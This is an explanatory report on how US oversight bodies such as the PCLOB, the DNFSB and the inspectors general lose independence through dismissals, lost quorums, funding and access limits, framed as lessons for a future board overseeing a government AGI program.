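# How US National Security Oversight Boards Lose Their Independence, and What a Board Overseeing an AGI Program Could Keep

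## What are these oversight bodies, and what does independence mean for them?

The United States government does a lot of work that outsiders cannot easily check because it is secret or highly technical. Over the past half-century, Congress has placed small watchdog bodies inside the executive branch to examine such work and report on it. They include the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programs; the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites; and the inspectors general (IGs), each of whom audits and investigates a particular federal agency.

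Congress wanted all of these bodies to be independent of the officials they examine, but they still belong to the executive branch. The president appoints most of their leaders, and executive departments hold the files they need. The weakness of this arrangement became a practical problem in January 2025, when dismissals and empty seats left both boards without enough members to act. Any board overseeing a government program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, would face the same problem. Such a program would probably also be secret and highly technical.

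### What each body does

The PCLOB reviews what the executive branch does to protect the country from terrorism, and asks whether agencies have weighed privacy and civil liberties properly. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 recommended such a board, and Congress created one in 2004 inside the Executive Office of the President. Hatch (2012), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, reports that critics saw it as a presidential appendage with no capacity for independent judgment. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The chair works full time and, according to the board's *History and Mission*, the other four work part time. Much of the board's reputation rests on its work on Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without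 a warrant. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* credits the board with a major role in exposing abuses there, because its members could read classified material about the program. The board can advise and report but cannot order anything. Its founding statute, section 2000ee of title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires its reports to list the proposals that the government carried out against its advice, so Congress evidently expected agencies to reject that advice at times.

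The DNFSB oversees the Department of Energy, which both runs and regulates the country's nuclear weapons sites. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes it as the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities on 10 active sites. The president appoints its five members, again with the Senate's consent, from among experts in nuclear safety. The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. Under the statute, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) reprints with its amendments, the Secretary of Energy accepts or rejects each recommendation in writing. If the Secretary rejects it, the board reaffirms or revises its advice, and the Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish with his reasons and send to Congress. Where the board sees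 an imminent or severe threat to public health, the decision goes to the president. The board can compel the Secretary to report information to it, but its reviews of new buildings "may not delay or prevent" construction.

Inspectors general (IGs) are the most numerous of these oversight bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer from Congress's research staff, counts 70 established by statute. The president appoints the 33 in cabinet departments and other large agencies, with Senate consent, while agency heads choose the 30 in smaller bodies. Seven more, including the one at the Central Intelligence Agency, work under separate laws. Congress adopted the model widely in 1978 because audit units had been reporting to the managers whose programs they audited. An IG can examine a whole program or a single employee's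 conduct, then send findings and recommendations to the agency head and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* notes that the law forbids giving IGs operating responsibilities, so an IG cannot run any part of the agency's programs.

None of these bodies can normally stop a program. The president, the agency's head, Congress and the courts have that power, and an oversight body's influence depends on persuading one of them to use it.

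### The rules on paper

A *principal officer* is a senior federal official whom the president appoints with Senate consent and who has no superior except the president. Members of the two boards fit that description fairly well. An IG fits it less well, because the U.S. Code puts each IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head.

*At-will removal* means the president can dismiss an official without giving a reason. Under *for-cause* protection, a statute limits dismissal to stated grounds, such as neglect of duty, so an official who has only displeased the White House has a legal argument for staying.

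A *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must be in office or present before a board can take formal action. *Holdover* is the continued service of a member whose term has expired and who has no successor yet. *Delegation* is a board's transfer of some of its powers to one member or to its staff. Boards often delegate when they expect to lose their quorum. For example, a board about to drop from four members to two might vote to let the executive director open new reviews until it regains a quorum. How much a board can delegate depends on its statute.

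For comparison, the table takes an inspector general whom the president appoints.

| | PCLOB | DNFSB | Typical inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five | Five | One official |
| Term | Six years, renewable; holdover of up to one year | Five years, with limits on a second term and no third; holdover only if leaving would break the quorum | No fixed term |
| Quorum | Three | Three; fewer may hold hearings | Does not apply |
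| Party balance | At most three members from one party | At most three members from one party | Selection without regard to party |
| Removal | No clause | No clause on members; the chair may remove two senior staff with the board's approval | President may remove, but must send Congress detailed written reasons 30 days beforehand |
| Main powers | Review programs, advise, see executive-branch records, ask the Attorney General to subpoena outsiders | Review standards and designs, investigate, recommend, issue subpoenas, set binding reporting requirements for the Secretary of Energy | Audit, investigate, issue subpoenas, recommend |
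| Reports to | President and Congress, at least twice a year | Secretary of Energy; annual report to Congress | Agency head and Congress |

The removal row is surprising because people tend to assume that an "independent" board has for-cause protection, and neither board's statute expressly provides it. The DNFSB's founding section in the U.S. Code uses the word "remove" only about the board's executive director of operations and its general counsel. Congress has not since added protection for board members. Counsel Stack's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* and *Establishment*, a legal database's annotated entries for the two provisions, list no amendment later than December 2022. The courts have had to decide how to interpret the omission.

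Inspectors general have limited protection from removal. Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places the procedure between unrestricted removal and removal only for cause. The president must give Congress the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days in advance. Congress added that phrase in 2022, and Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* explains that it requires the president to say more about his grounds without limiting what they may be. The printed Code still has only the older word "reasons", which Counsel Stack's *Appointments* traces to a recodification enacted four days after the change but based on the law as it stood in October 2021. The clause mainly delays removal, giving Congress a month to object and the office a month to hand over its investigations in good order.

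### Five parts of independence

An oversight body can be independent in one respect and helpless in another, so it is more useful to consider five things separately: tenure, enough members to act, money, access to information, and freedom to publish. A body can lack any one of these while having the other four. For example, imagine a five-seat board with a quorum of three that oversees a secret satellite program.

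Tenure is the members' security in their posts. Suppose the president dismisses one member a week after she circulates a draft that criticizes the program. Four members remain, one more than the quorum, with their full budget and access to the files, and no one interferes with the final text. They will still write the next draft knowing what happened to her, and they may soften it without being asked. The Congressional Research Service writes in a legal analysis that removal is such an effective means of presidential control that protection from it is perhaps the best way for Congress to encourage autonomy. A fixed term is a weaker safeguard, because a president who is free to dismiss members need not wait for the term to end.

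A board has a working membership when enough people are in office for it to act. It can lose that even if the president dismisses nobody and every member has complete legal protection. If three terms expire and the White House sends the Senate no nominees, the two remaining members can still read every file and spend the whole budget, and nobody censors their work, but they are too few to adopt a report. This kind of failure is harder to fight than a dismissal because it requires no decision that anyone could challenge.

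The PCLOB and the DNFSB have different defenses against losing a quorum. A PCLOB member may stay for up to a year after the term ends, but the statute provides no substitute for a lost quorum. The DNFSB has more protection. If the president has not nominated anyone within 180 days after a member's term expires, he must explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and again every 90 days until he does. If the board loses its quorum, the chair may carry on its functions for up to a year, but recommendations and new investigations need the agreement of another serving member and a 30-day wait after notice to Congress. Those actions therefore require at least two members. GAO found the board down to two in January 2025, and its officials worried that the Department of Energy would take letters from a depleted board less seriously.

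A board can lose access to its money even when all five members are secure in their seats. Suppose Congress votes the satellite board its usual budget, but the White House budget office holds up the *apportionment*, the step that releases appropriated money for an agency to spend. The analysts leave for other jobs. The agency it oversees keeps delivering documents as the law requires, and the board is still free to publish, but only the five members, four of them part-time, are left to read the documents and write the reports.

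Congress has protected some of these bodies' funds better than others. The larger IG offices have their own appropriations accounts, so an agency head cannot cut an IG's money once Congress has set the amount. Each year the DNFSB must send Congress a letter certifying that the president's budget request is enough for its mission. The law authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for the PCLOB, which sets no minimum.

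Outsiders find a loss of access to information harder to notice than any other loss of independence. Suppose the satellite agency leaves the board's members, budget and publications alone but withholds the logs for one group of satellites. The board then publishes a careful report on everything else. Readers may well think the report clears the whole program, in which case it does more harm than publishing nothing would have.

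The PCLOB's statute gives the board broad access to information but little power to enforce it. The board may see any relevant executive branch records, including classified ones, except for a category that covers covert action. If an agency refuses, the board complains to the head of that agency, who must then provide the material. The statute provides no further step, and the subpoenas that the board can request from the Attorney General do not apply to federal agencies. The DNFSB has a stronger right, to "prompt and unfettered access," and the Secretary of Energy may refuse only a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for his or her duties. When the Secretary denies a written request, the Secretary and the board must each report the denial to Congress, on a twice-yearly schedule. The arrangement is still awkward because the Secretary also grants the clearances.

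A board needs freedom to publish so that others can learn what it has found. Suppose the satellite board has all five members, enough staff and every log, and discovers a serious fault. The agency then classifies the finding. A few cleared members of Congress can read the full report, though they cannot discuss it in public, and the public version is two uninformative pages. A regulator could still order a repair, but a board that can only make recommendations has lost most of its leverage, because an official faces few consequences for rejecting secret advice.

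Both boards' statutes require openness, with exceptions for classified information. The PCLOB must write its reports in unclassified form as far as possible and put the rest in a classified annex. The DNFSB must publish its recommendations and the Secretary's correspondence about them, except where the information is classified. The PCLOB's reports to congressional committees must also include the views of members in the minority, so a majority that sides with the White House cannot keep a colleague's dissent from Congress.

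## How did the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lose its quorum?

In January 2025 the White House dismissed three of the board's four members. The board needs three members to act, so it has been unable to act as a board since. When two of the dismissed members sued, government lawyers correctly told the judge that the board had worked below quorum for large portions of its history. Counting only the gaps with clear dates, the board had too few members to act, or none at all, for about eight and a half of the 21 years between December 2004, when Congress created it, and April 2026. But the earlier gaps arose because presidents and senators were slow to fill seats, not because a president had removed members, as happened in 2025.

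### The gaps before 2025

When the 9/11 Commission proposed the board in July 2004, the commissioners thought the public had given the government enormous new authority to fight terrorism, and someone should check whether officials kept their commitments on civil liberties.

Congress passed the law that December but gave the board little independence from the president. The first board was part of the Executive Office and worked under the president's "general supervision." Its members served at his pleasure, and only the chair and vice chair needed Senate approval. The Director of National Intelligence could withhold information from the board on national security grounds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history at length in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), its ruling in the dismissed members' lawsuit.

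The board did not meet until March 2006, 15 months after the law passed. White House officials then made more than 200 revisions to its first annual report to Congress. They deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials themselves considered potentially problematic for civil liberties. Lanny Davis, a member of the board, resigned over the edits. He told a House subcommittee in July 2007 that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated the members as its own staff.

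Congress rewrote the law the next month. It moved the board out of the Executive Office and introduced the fixed terms, the party limit and Senate confirmation for every member. It deleted the clauses on service at the president's pleasure and on his general supervision without adding anything about dismissal, and the later lawsuit is largely about how to interpret that omission. Congress considered giving the board its own subpoena power but decided against it.

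The reform that was supposed to make the board independent left it empty for four and a half years. The old members' service ended in January 2008, and the Senate did not confirm new ones until August 2012. President Obama nominated two people in early 2011, but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, pointed out that the board would still lack a quorum if the Senate confirmed both. The group thought a working board might have contributed to the debate at the time over military detention.

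The next long gap began soon after President Trump first took office. The board had only one member from March 2017 to September 2018. The Senate confirmed three members on October 11, 2018, according to *Senate confirms PCLOB members ahead of Privacy Shield second-annual review* (Dissent, 2018), a post on a privacy blog. The board therefore lacked a quorum for at least 19 months.

A shorter gap probably followed a few years later. When the Senate confirmed Sharon Bradford Franklin as chair and Beth Williams as a member in early 2022, *US Senate confirms new PCLOB chair, member*, a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, named only two sitting members who welcomed them. Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc said the appointments would let the board carry out its mission fully.

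### What the board changed when it had a quorum

The board's best-known success was helping to end the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of records of Americans' domestic phone calls. The records, collected under section 215 of the Patriot Act, showed who called whom, when and for how long. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the program in 2013. In January 2014 a majority of three members concluded that the statute did not authorize the program and that the government should end it; two members disagreed about the law. A federal appeals court adopted the majority's reading in May 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection a month later. The board cannot claim all the credit, because Snowden had already turned the program into a political scandal, but members who had seen the classified record gave judges and legislators a legal argument they could use.

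The board's July 2014 report on section 702 was much more favorable to the government, as the members found the core of the program lawful and valuable. The report was the first full unclassified description of how the program worked, and judges have relied on it since. In 2019, a federal appeals court in New York noted that many of the procedures were still secret and based its account of the program largely on the board's report.

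The 2014 report also raised concerns about "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from that person. The members asked the NSA to study how to limit it. The NSA stopped the practice in 2017, and Congress banned it in 2024. The NSA's immediate reason for stopping was its discovery that analysts had broken its search rules, so the board's influence was at most indirect.

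By the time of the board's September 2023 report, the main dispute was about searches for Americans' messages. Section 702 collection targets foreigners but also picks up the messages of Americans who communicate with them. An analyst can then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address, which officials call a U.S. person query. The report detailed significant problems with these queries at the FBI. A majority of three wanted a court to approve them. Williams and Richard DiZinno, the board's other Republican at the time, objected, and the board printed their objections with the report.

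Congress followed part of this advice. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 renewed section 702 for two years and required prior approval for FBI queries about Americans, along with audits, training and discipline, but not a warrant. Several of these measures extended changes the FBI had begun to make in 2021, so the board again shares the credit.

### The removals of January 2025

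At the start of 2025 the board had four members. Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc were Democrats, and Williams was a Republican. The fifth seat was empty. (The court's opinion mentions two vacancies, but it also names four sitting members of a five-seat board.)

Published accounts give different dates for the dismissals, a discrepancy the court record explains. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board Discusses What He Considers at Stake* (2025), an interview with LeBlanc, dates them to January 22. The Record's *Democrat members of US surveillance watchdog fired after refusing to resign* reports that the White House informed the members on a Monday afternoon, which was January 27.

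On January 21, Trent Morse, the deputy director of presidential personnel, emailed each of the three Democrats. He asked them to resign by close of business on January 23 and said if they didn't, their positions would be terminated. He gave no reason. None of them resigned.

According to LeBlanc and Felten, Williams told the staff on January 23 that the three Democrats would lose their posts that evening, and asked staff members to stay late to carry out the removals. The government objected that this was hearsay but offered no other account, and the judge accepted LeBlanc and Felten's. The two men heard nothing more that day and kept working.

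On Monday, January 27, Morse told Williams to proceed, and she directed the staff to cut off the members' email, bar them from the offices and take them off the website. Morse then emailed the members at their private addresses to confirm that their positions had ended four days earlier, "on Thursday, January 23, 2025, at 17:01." LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's official action, and Morse replied that the email was the official action. Felten asked for the same thing and got no answer.

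Normal turnover would have weakened the board even without the dismissals. Franklin's permitted extra year of service ended on January 29, 2025, so her dismissal shortened her service by only six days. Felten's term ended on the same date, but he could have stayed on until January 2026. LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. With no dismissals or appointments, the board would have had three members, just enough for a quorum, until the end of January 2026, and two after that. The dismissals therefore ended the quorum about a year early, and the board had planned to complete its next report on section 702 in that year.

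LeBlanc and Felten won in the trial court in May 2025, but the government appealed, and Williams was still the only member in April 2026. That month's staff report lists no other members, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* page records her speaking as a board member at a privacy conference in Venice on April 21.

### What one member can do

On October 23, 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy on what the agency could do without one and without a chair. Under the policy, staff may continue projects that a quorum had already opened and publish the results as staff reports. Individual members may also publish under their own names.

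Without a quorum, the policy also bars the agency from giving advice in the board's name, issuing board reports, sending Congress the twice-yearly report that the statute requires, or asking the Attorney General for a subpoena. LeBlanc and other critics of the removals stressed that the agency cannot open new projects either, so its agenda remains as the members left it in January 2025. That agenda included section 702, facial recognition at airports, the FBI's use of publicly available information, and Homeland Security teams that examine travelers' phones at the border. If an intelligence agency had started a new surveillance program in March 2025, the staff could not have opened a review of it.

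The most important clause lets the remaining members restrict what the staff does if they agree unanimously. This works reasonably well with two members from different parties, because either one can stop the other from shutting a project down. With only one member, the clause gives the staff no protection, because she can impose restrictions alone. Judge Reggie Walton, who decided the lawsuit, concluded that Williams controlled every staff activity and report on her own. He did not say in his opinion that she had blocked any particular project.

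The two sides disagreed about how much the loss of a quorum mattered. In January 2025 the agency said in a statement, quoted by the Chicago radio station WLS-AM, that it had "significant ability to continue functioning" with its staff and Williams. The government's lawyers made the same argument in court, adding that an update on section 702 would be short because the board had published about 300 pages on the subject less than two years before. Walton was not persuaded, because Congress had expanded parts of the surveillance law in 2024 and the members would have had new questions to answer. He also objected that Congress would not receive the minority views that the statute requires.

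### The 2026 report on section 702

The first serious test of the reduced board was its report on Section 702, which was due to expire on April 20, 2026. LeBlanc and Felten had told the court that the board would very probably not finish the report in time without them. On April 2, the staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which describes how the program had changed since 2023. The report came from a project that the members had approved in December 2024, weeks before the dismissals.

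The staff concluded that section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained section 702 information that the NSA had reported, up from 59 percent in 2024. The staff found that the NSA and the FBI had followed the rules on choosing foreign targets more than 99.8 percent of the time. They judged that the 2024 reforms had helped privacy so far but cautioned that it was too early for a full assessment.

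The staff reported that the FBI's searches for Americans fell about 87 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. About 98.5 percent of the searches from April to November 2024 complied with the rules. Government officials told the staff that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might be discouraging agents from making searches they should make, and the staff warned that threats could go unnoticed as a result. The staff also suggested that the use of section 702 data to vet foreign travelers might be falling short of what Congress wanted.

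Some of these findings have support from sources other than Williams and her staff. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be making improper searches for Americans on a large scale, and the court that supervises the program had noted improvement that March. The staff's emphasis is easier to question, because their summary gives only the fall in searches since 2023. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) compared the FBI's 2025 figure with the 5,518 searches in 2024, and the number had risen by about a third. The summary also reports that searches on sensitive subjects, such as political, media and religious figures, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, but does not explain the increase.

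No dissenting member was left to press these points in print, and this is the largest difference between a staff report and a board report. In 2023 Williams was in the minority, and the members who outvoted her had to publish her disagreement. In 2026 the only views available were hers and those of the staff whose work she could restrict. Members also do not vote on a staff report, so none of them formally endorses its findings, and Congress cannot count it as the board's advice.

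Readers could easily miss that a quorum never voted on the report, which explains this in its first footnote. The cover has the board's name at the top and the same title as the 2014 and 2023 reports, followed by the words "staff report," and the text repeatedly presents assessments as PCLOB's. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) attributed the findings to the board and called it independent and bipartisan. That was a reasonable description of the agency Congress designed, but it did not fit the agency that produced this report.

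Supporters of the surveillance law focused on the report's findings. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the staff's conclusions a strong case for renewal. It recommended the report especially to members of Congress who wanted assurance that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith, and it did not mention the board's missing members. An agency spokesperson defended the staff reports to Nextgov, saying the agency was issuing them under rules the board had adopted when it had a quorum.

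Critics objected that the report came from a single member. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said that member was hostile to civil liberties concerns and that nobody should take the report seriously. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, called it a "BethCLOB report." The libertarian Cato Institute described it as a solo publication by Williams and quoted Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, who complained that the report did not address his concerns about a secret interpretation of section 702.

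These critics had wanted tighter limits on section 702 long before the dismissals, and they might well have disliked a board report too. Calling the report a solo work understates the role of the staff, who held briefings with five agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and reviewed classified material. But the critics' main point holds even if every number in the report is correct. A member of Congress with doubts about the program could not learn from the report whether a skeptic with the same access would have reached the same conclusions.

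The report does not seem to have determined what happened to section 702. Congress extended the authority past April, but it lapsed on a Friday night in June, Yurk and Behrmann (2026) reported in *An empty committee room defines Senate-White House relations*. Senate Democrats had refused to renew it because of the president's choice of a temporary intelligence chief, and the president then demanded that a voter identification bill go with it. Even a unanimous report from five members seems unlikely to have settled that dispute.

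### Why Europe relies on the board

The board's condition matters outside the United States because of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a commercial agreement that dates from July 2023. European Union law lets companies send personal data to another country freely only if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, finds that the country protects it adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

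The framework rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order requires US signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications, to be necessary and proportionate. It lists twelve purposes for which agencies may collect such intelligence and four for which they may not. It also set up a process for Europeans to complain about misuse of their data, with a new Data Protection Review Court as the final stage.

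LeBlanc explained in the Just Security interview that the order encourages the board to recommend judges for this system's review court and to check whether the complaints process follows its own rules. The order could only encourage this, because the board was an independent agency and the president did not give it instructions. The board formally accepted both tasks. Its public reports also help the Commission decide whether American practice meets European standards, and LeBlanc said US officials often presented the board to the Europeans as a central part of American oversight.

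European interest may have helped the board before. The confirmations that ended the 2017–2018 gap came shortly before the European Commission's yearly review of the previous data agreement, and Law360 linked the two in its headline, *Sens. OK Privacy Board Picks Ahead Of EU Data Deal Review*. If Washington filled the seats partly to satisfy Brussels, then the EU's leverage over the data agreement did more to restore the board's membership than American law had.

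LeBlanc argued that the dismissals undermine the framework because a member who can be fired for belonging to the wrong party can also be fired for a critical report. He had lost his own post and was about to sue, so he had an interest in making the damage sound serious. The agency has continued some of the work, and in September 2025, with Williams as its only member, it published a review of the procedures that the intelligence agencies had adopted under Biden's order. The Europeans now have a document to read, as Congress did with section 702, but no bipartisan board voted on it.

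European judges have not yet ruled on the effect of the dismissals. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in *Latombe v Commission*. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had argued, among other things, that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent. The General Court disagreed, citing limits on when the Attorney General could dismiss that court's judges. But it assessed the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, when the American board still had a quorum. It also noted that the Commission must keep monitoring US practice and can suspend or withdraw its approval if the protections weaken. Latombe appealed to the EU's highest court that October.

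## What can the nuclear weapons safety board do with one member left?

The DNFSB shrank to one member without any dismissals. The board lost its quorum when its chair left in January 2025, and another member's term ran out that October. Patricia Lee has been the only member since. She cannot issue the formal recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must answer, but the board's staff still inspect weapons sites and write to the department about what they find. The value of that work depends on whether the department lets them in and answers their letters, and in 2026 it did much less of both.

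### How a concern reaches the Secretary

Most of the board's work starts with people at the sites. In mid-2025 the agency had about 110 employees, roughly two thirds of them in technical jobs. Resident inspectors work at five of the ten sites, including Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and send the board weekly reports. Other engineers cover the remaining five and report monthly.

The staff also pick subjects for closer review. They send a site an agenda of questions, ask for documents and meet the engineers responsible. If they find something serious, the board writes to the Secretary. Some letters only pass on information, while others contain a reporting requirement, which means the department must provide a written report or a briefing by a set date. GAO counted 20 letters with technical reports in fiscal 2024, 10 of them with a reporting requirement.

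One of them concerned a plutonium plant under construction at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for an explanation. The department later added local alarms and better fire suppression, and the board commended the upgrades in May 2025. The department may have planned some of them anyway.

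A formal recommendation is rarer and sets off a series of deadlines. The Secretary has 45 days after publication to accept or reject it. If he accepts, he has 90 days to send the board a plan for carrying it out, or 135 if he notifies Congress that he needs longer. He must then complete the plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress. The Department of Energy (2026) acknowledges in its annual report on its dealings with the board that most plans take more than a year.

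### The plutonium building at Los Alamos

The board used nearly all of these tools on PF-4, the Los Alamos building where workers make plutonium pits, the cores that trigger nuclear weapons. Congress wants 30 pits a year by 2030, so the laboratory is upgrading the building while using it.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites, needed a new safety analysis for PF-4, the document in which operators list possible accidents and the equipment and rules meant to prevent them. In fiscal 2024 the department gave the board a draft. The board's staff commented, and NNSA's reviewers adopted the comments they agreed with. The board also looked into several incidents in which gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium, had lost their seal. In April 2024 it required a briefing, which NNSA and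 the laboratory gave that August. The staff then began checking how the laboratory ensures the quality of the gloveboxes it buys.

Board members toured the building in August 2025, and on October 10 the board published its review of the safety analysis. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), the board concluded that the department was putting new production capability ahead of safety infrastructure. Several safety claims depended on assumptions that nobody could technically verify, some of them too optimistic. Projects to improve the gloveboxes and to prevent fires after an earthquake had fallen behind. The board also repeated its old objection that ventilation systems should keep drawing air through filters during an accident. The department prefers passive confinement, which may let some unfiltered air escape.

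The review asked the department to consider putting the safety projects first. If the department had refused, the board could normally have made a formal recommendation. But the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left eight days later, and a board without a quorum needs at least two members to make one.

The board's staff kept requesting information, including NNSA's draft plan for improving pit production and a study of pit production that the Energy Department's internal reviewers had completed. They asked for the plan because the memorandum that launched the effort mentioned reducing some safety requirements. DNFSB (2026), an April 29 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, reported that the staff had received neither document.

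An earlier case at the same laboratory shows what a recommendation can add. The board found that Los Alamos had not properly analyzed accidents involving trucks that carry radioactive material around the site, such as a crash off a steep cliff. In January 2024, when it had only two members, the board issued a recommendation, apparently under the one-year exception for a board without a quorum. The department produced a plan that October with six deliverables. It sent the board one, a study of how widespread the problem was, in August 2025. Work on another stalled because the department had paused changes to its standards while it dealt with new executive orders. In the first half of 2026, the department met none of its outstanding commitments under the board's open recommendations.

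Even when the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the repairs may not get done. But the recommendation does produce a public plan with dates, and without that plan Congress would have trouble telling when the department was late.

### From five members to one

The board last had five members in 2017. It had three for most of the next few years, until a resignation in October 2023 left it with two and without a quorum for the first time in its history. Lee's confirmation in July 2024 restored the quorum, but the board lost it again when the chair, Joyce Connery, left in January 2025. Summers ran the board as acting chairman until his term ended on October 18.

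The White House could have filled the seats at any point. President Biden announced in May 2024 that he intended to nominate William White, but White never joined the board. By late 2025, the board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees. As of April 30, 2026, DNFSB's *Press Releases* page showed no new member after Lee. nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' notice from August, still counted one member and blamed administrations of both parties. No nomination seems to have followed by early December 2026.

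Even a president willing to fill the empty seats would need time. Biden announced his choice of Lee in February 2023, and the Senate confirmed her 17 months later. A member's five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat expires, even if the seat is empty, so nearly two years of Lee's term had passed when she took office in September 2024. Her term ends in about the autumn of 2027, and she cannot serve a second one. If the president named two people in December 2026 and their confirmations took as long as Lee's, they would be confirmed in the spring of 2028, after she had left, and the board would have two members and still no quorum.

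### A rule that stops working when the board needs it

Board members could once stay past the end of their terms until a successor arrived. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress limited this to members the board needs for its quorum.

A member whose term expires may stay only if leaving would break the board's three-member quorum, which happens only when the board has exactly three members. If it has four, the remaining three are still a quorum, and if it has two, it has already lost its quorum. In both cases the member must leave.

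The rule therefore did not force Connery out. The board had three members, so she could have stayed under the exception even if her term was over, but the rule does not require anyone to stay. After she left, Summers could not stay past the end of his term, as GAO had warned in September 2025, six weeks before it ended. The PCLOB's rule allows an extra year regardless of quorum, and under that rule he could have stayed until October 2026.

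Board officials told GAO that Congress restricted holdovers to make sure that members who would not cooperate eventually left. In 2018 two outside reviews blamed most of the board's troubles on its members, who were on bad terms with one another. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit hired by the board, wrote one review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general, who also audits the board, wrote the other. The reviews described members who distrusted the staff and staff who had lost confidence in the members. On the 2017 survey of federal employees, the agency scored about 39 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction.

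By 2025 the quarrels were largely over. Every member from 2018 had left, the survey score had risen to 70, and GAO found that the agency had fully carried out 36 of 41 recommendations from GAO and the other reviewers. However, almost 60 percent of the agency's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024. The rule was also still in place, and its main effect in 2025 was to remove a member who had not been accused of feuding.

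In 2017 the board's own chair, the Republican Sean Sullivan, proposed that the White House abolish or shrink it, arguing that the Energy Department could look after safety without so much outside help. This is the most serious argument against the board, because the department has several layers of its own reviewers and much of what the board's staff examine turns out to be in order. In 2025, for example, the board judged that the programs to prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions at Los Alamos, Savannah River and the Y-12 site in Tennessee were working well. Whether the department's own reviewers are enough depends on what happens when their superiors overrule them.

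### What the board could still do

The day before Summers left, the board wrote to the Secretary that its staff would carry on. Summers had delegated some of his powers to the staff, including issuing reporting requirements. Lee seems not to have inherited his title. Shetty calls her the acting chairman, but she signs her letters as "Board Member."

The board lost the ability to make recommendations or open formal investigations on October 18, 2025, when no second member was left to agree to them. The chair's one-year authority over the board's other functions ended in January 2026. Board officials told GAO that hearings would stop too, although the statute lets fewer members than a quorum hold them.

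GAO expected the technical staff to keep working after that, but it thought the agency could offer essentially only non-binding advice. The board's recommendations never bound the Secretary either, but he had to answer them in public.

The board says it can still set reporting requirements. It set new ones in March and April 2026, after the one year in which its chairman could do so without a quorum, and told the Secretary that the law allowed it to delegate such functions to staff. Some career officials at the department have replied that they need not respond to certain requests because the board has no quorum. The board has the stronger argument on the duty to cooperate, since the statute does not make that duty depend on a quorum. Its position on new reporting requirements is less secure, because it is unclear whether staff can keep using the chairman's power after his year has ended.

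The board did a fair amount in 2025 with two members. It closed two old recommendations after the department had acted on them. In June it wrote about the aging hoists that workers would need to escape from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. The department agreed that the hoists were unreliable but denied that they were unsafe, and it planned repairs. On October 17 the board sent the results of a formal investigation at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Employees had complained about quality checks on parts that keep the explosives safe. The investigators found 19 possible improvements, and the board asked for a response by April 15, 2026, but did not get one.

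### Who decides what the board may see

The two agencies had fought over access before. In 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. It let officials decide for themselves that a facility or document was outside the board's jurisdiction. It also excluded workers inside a site's boundary from the "public" whose safety the board was supposed to protect.

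Congress rejected both ideas in the same fiscal 2020 act that limited holdovers. It wrote into the statute that the board protects workers as well as the public, and that the board has a right of access to whatever it considers necessary. The department replaced the order in June 2020, but the department and the board still interpreted it differently. Congress told them to put in writing how they would work together, and they signed a memorandum of understanding in 2022.

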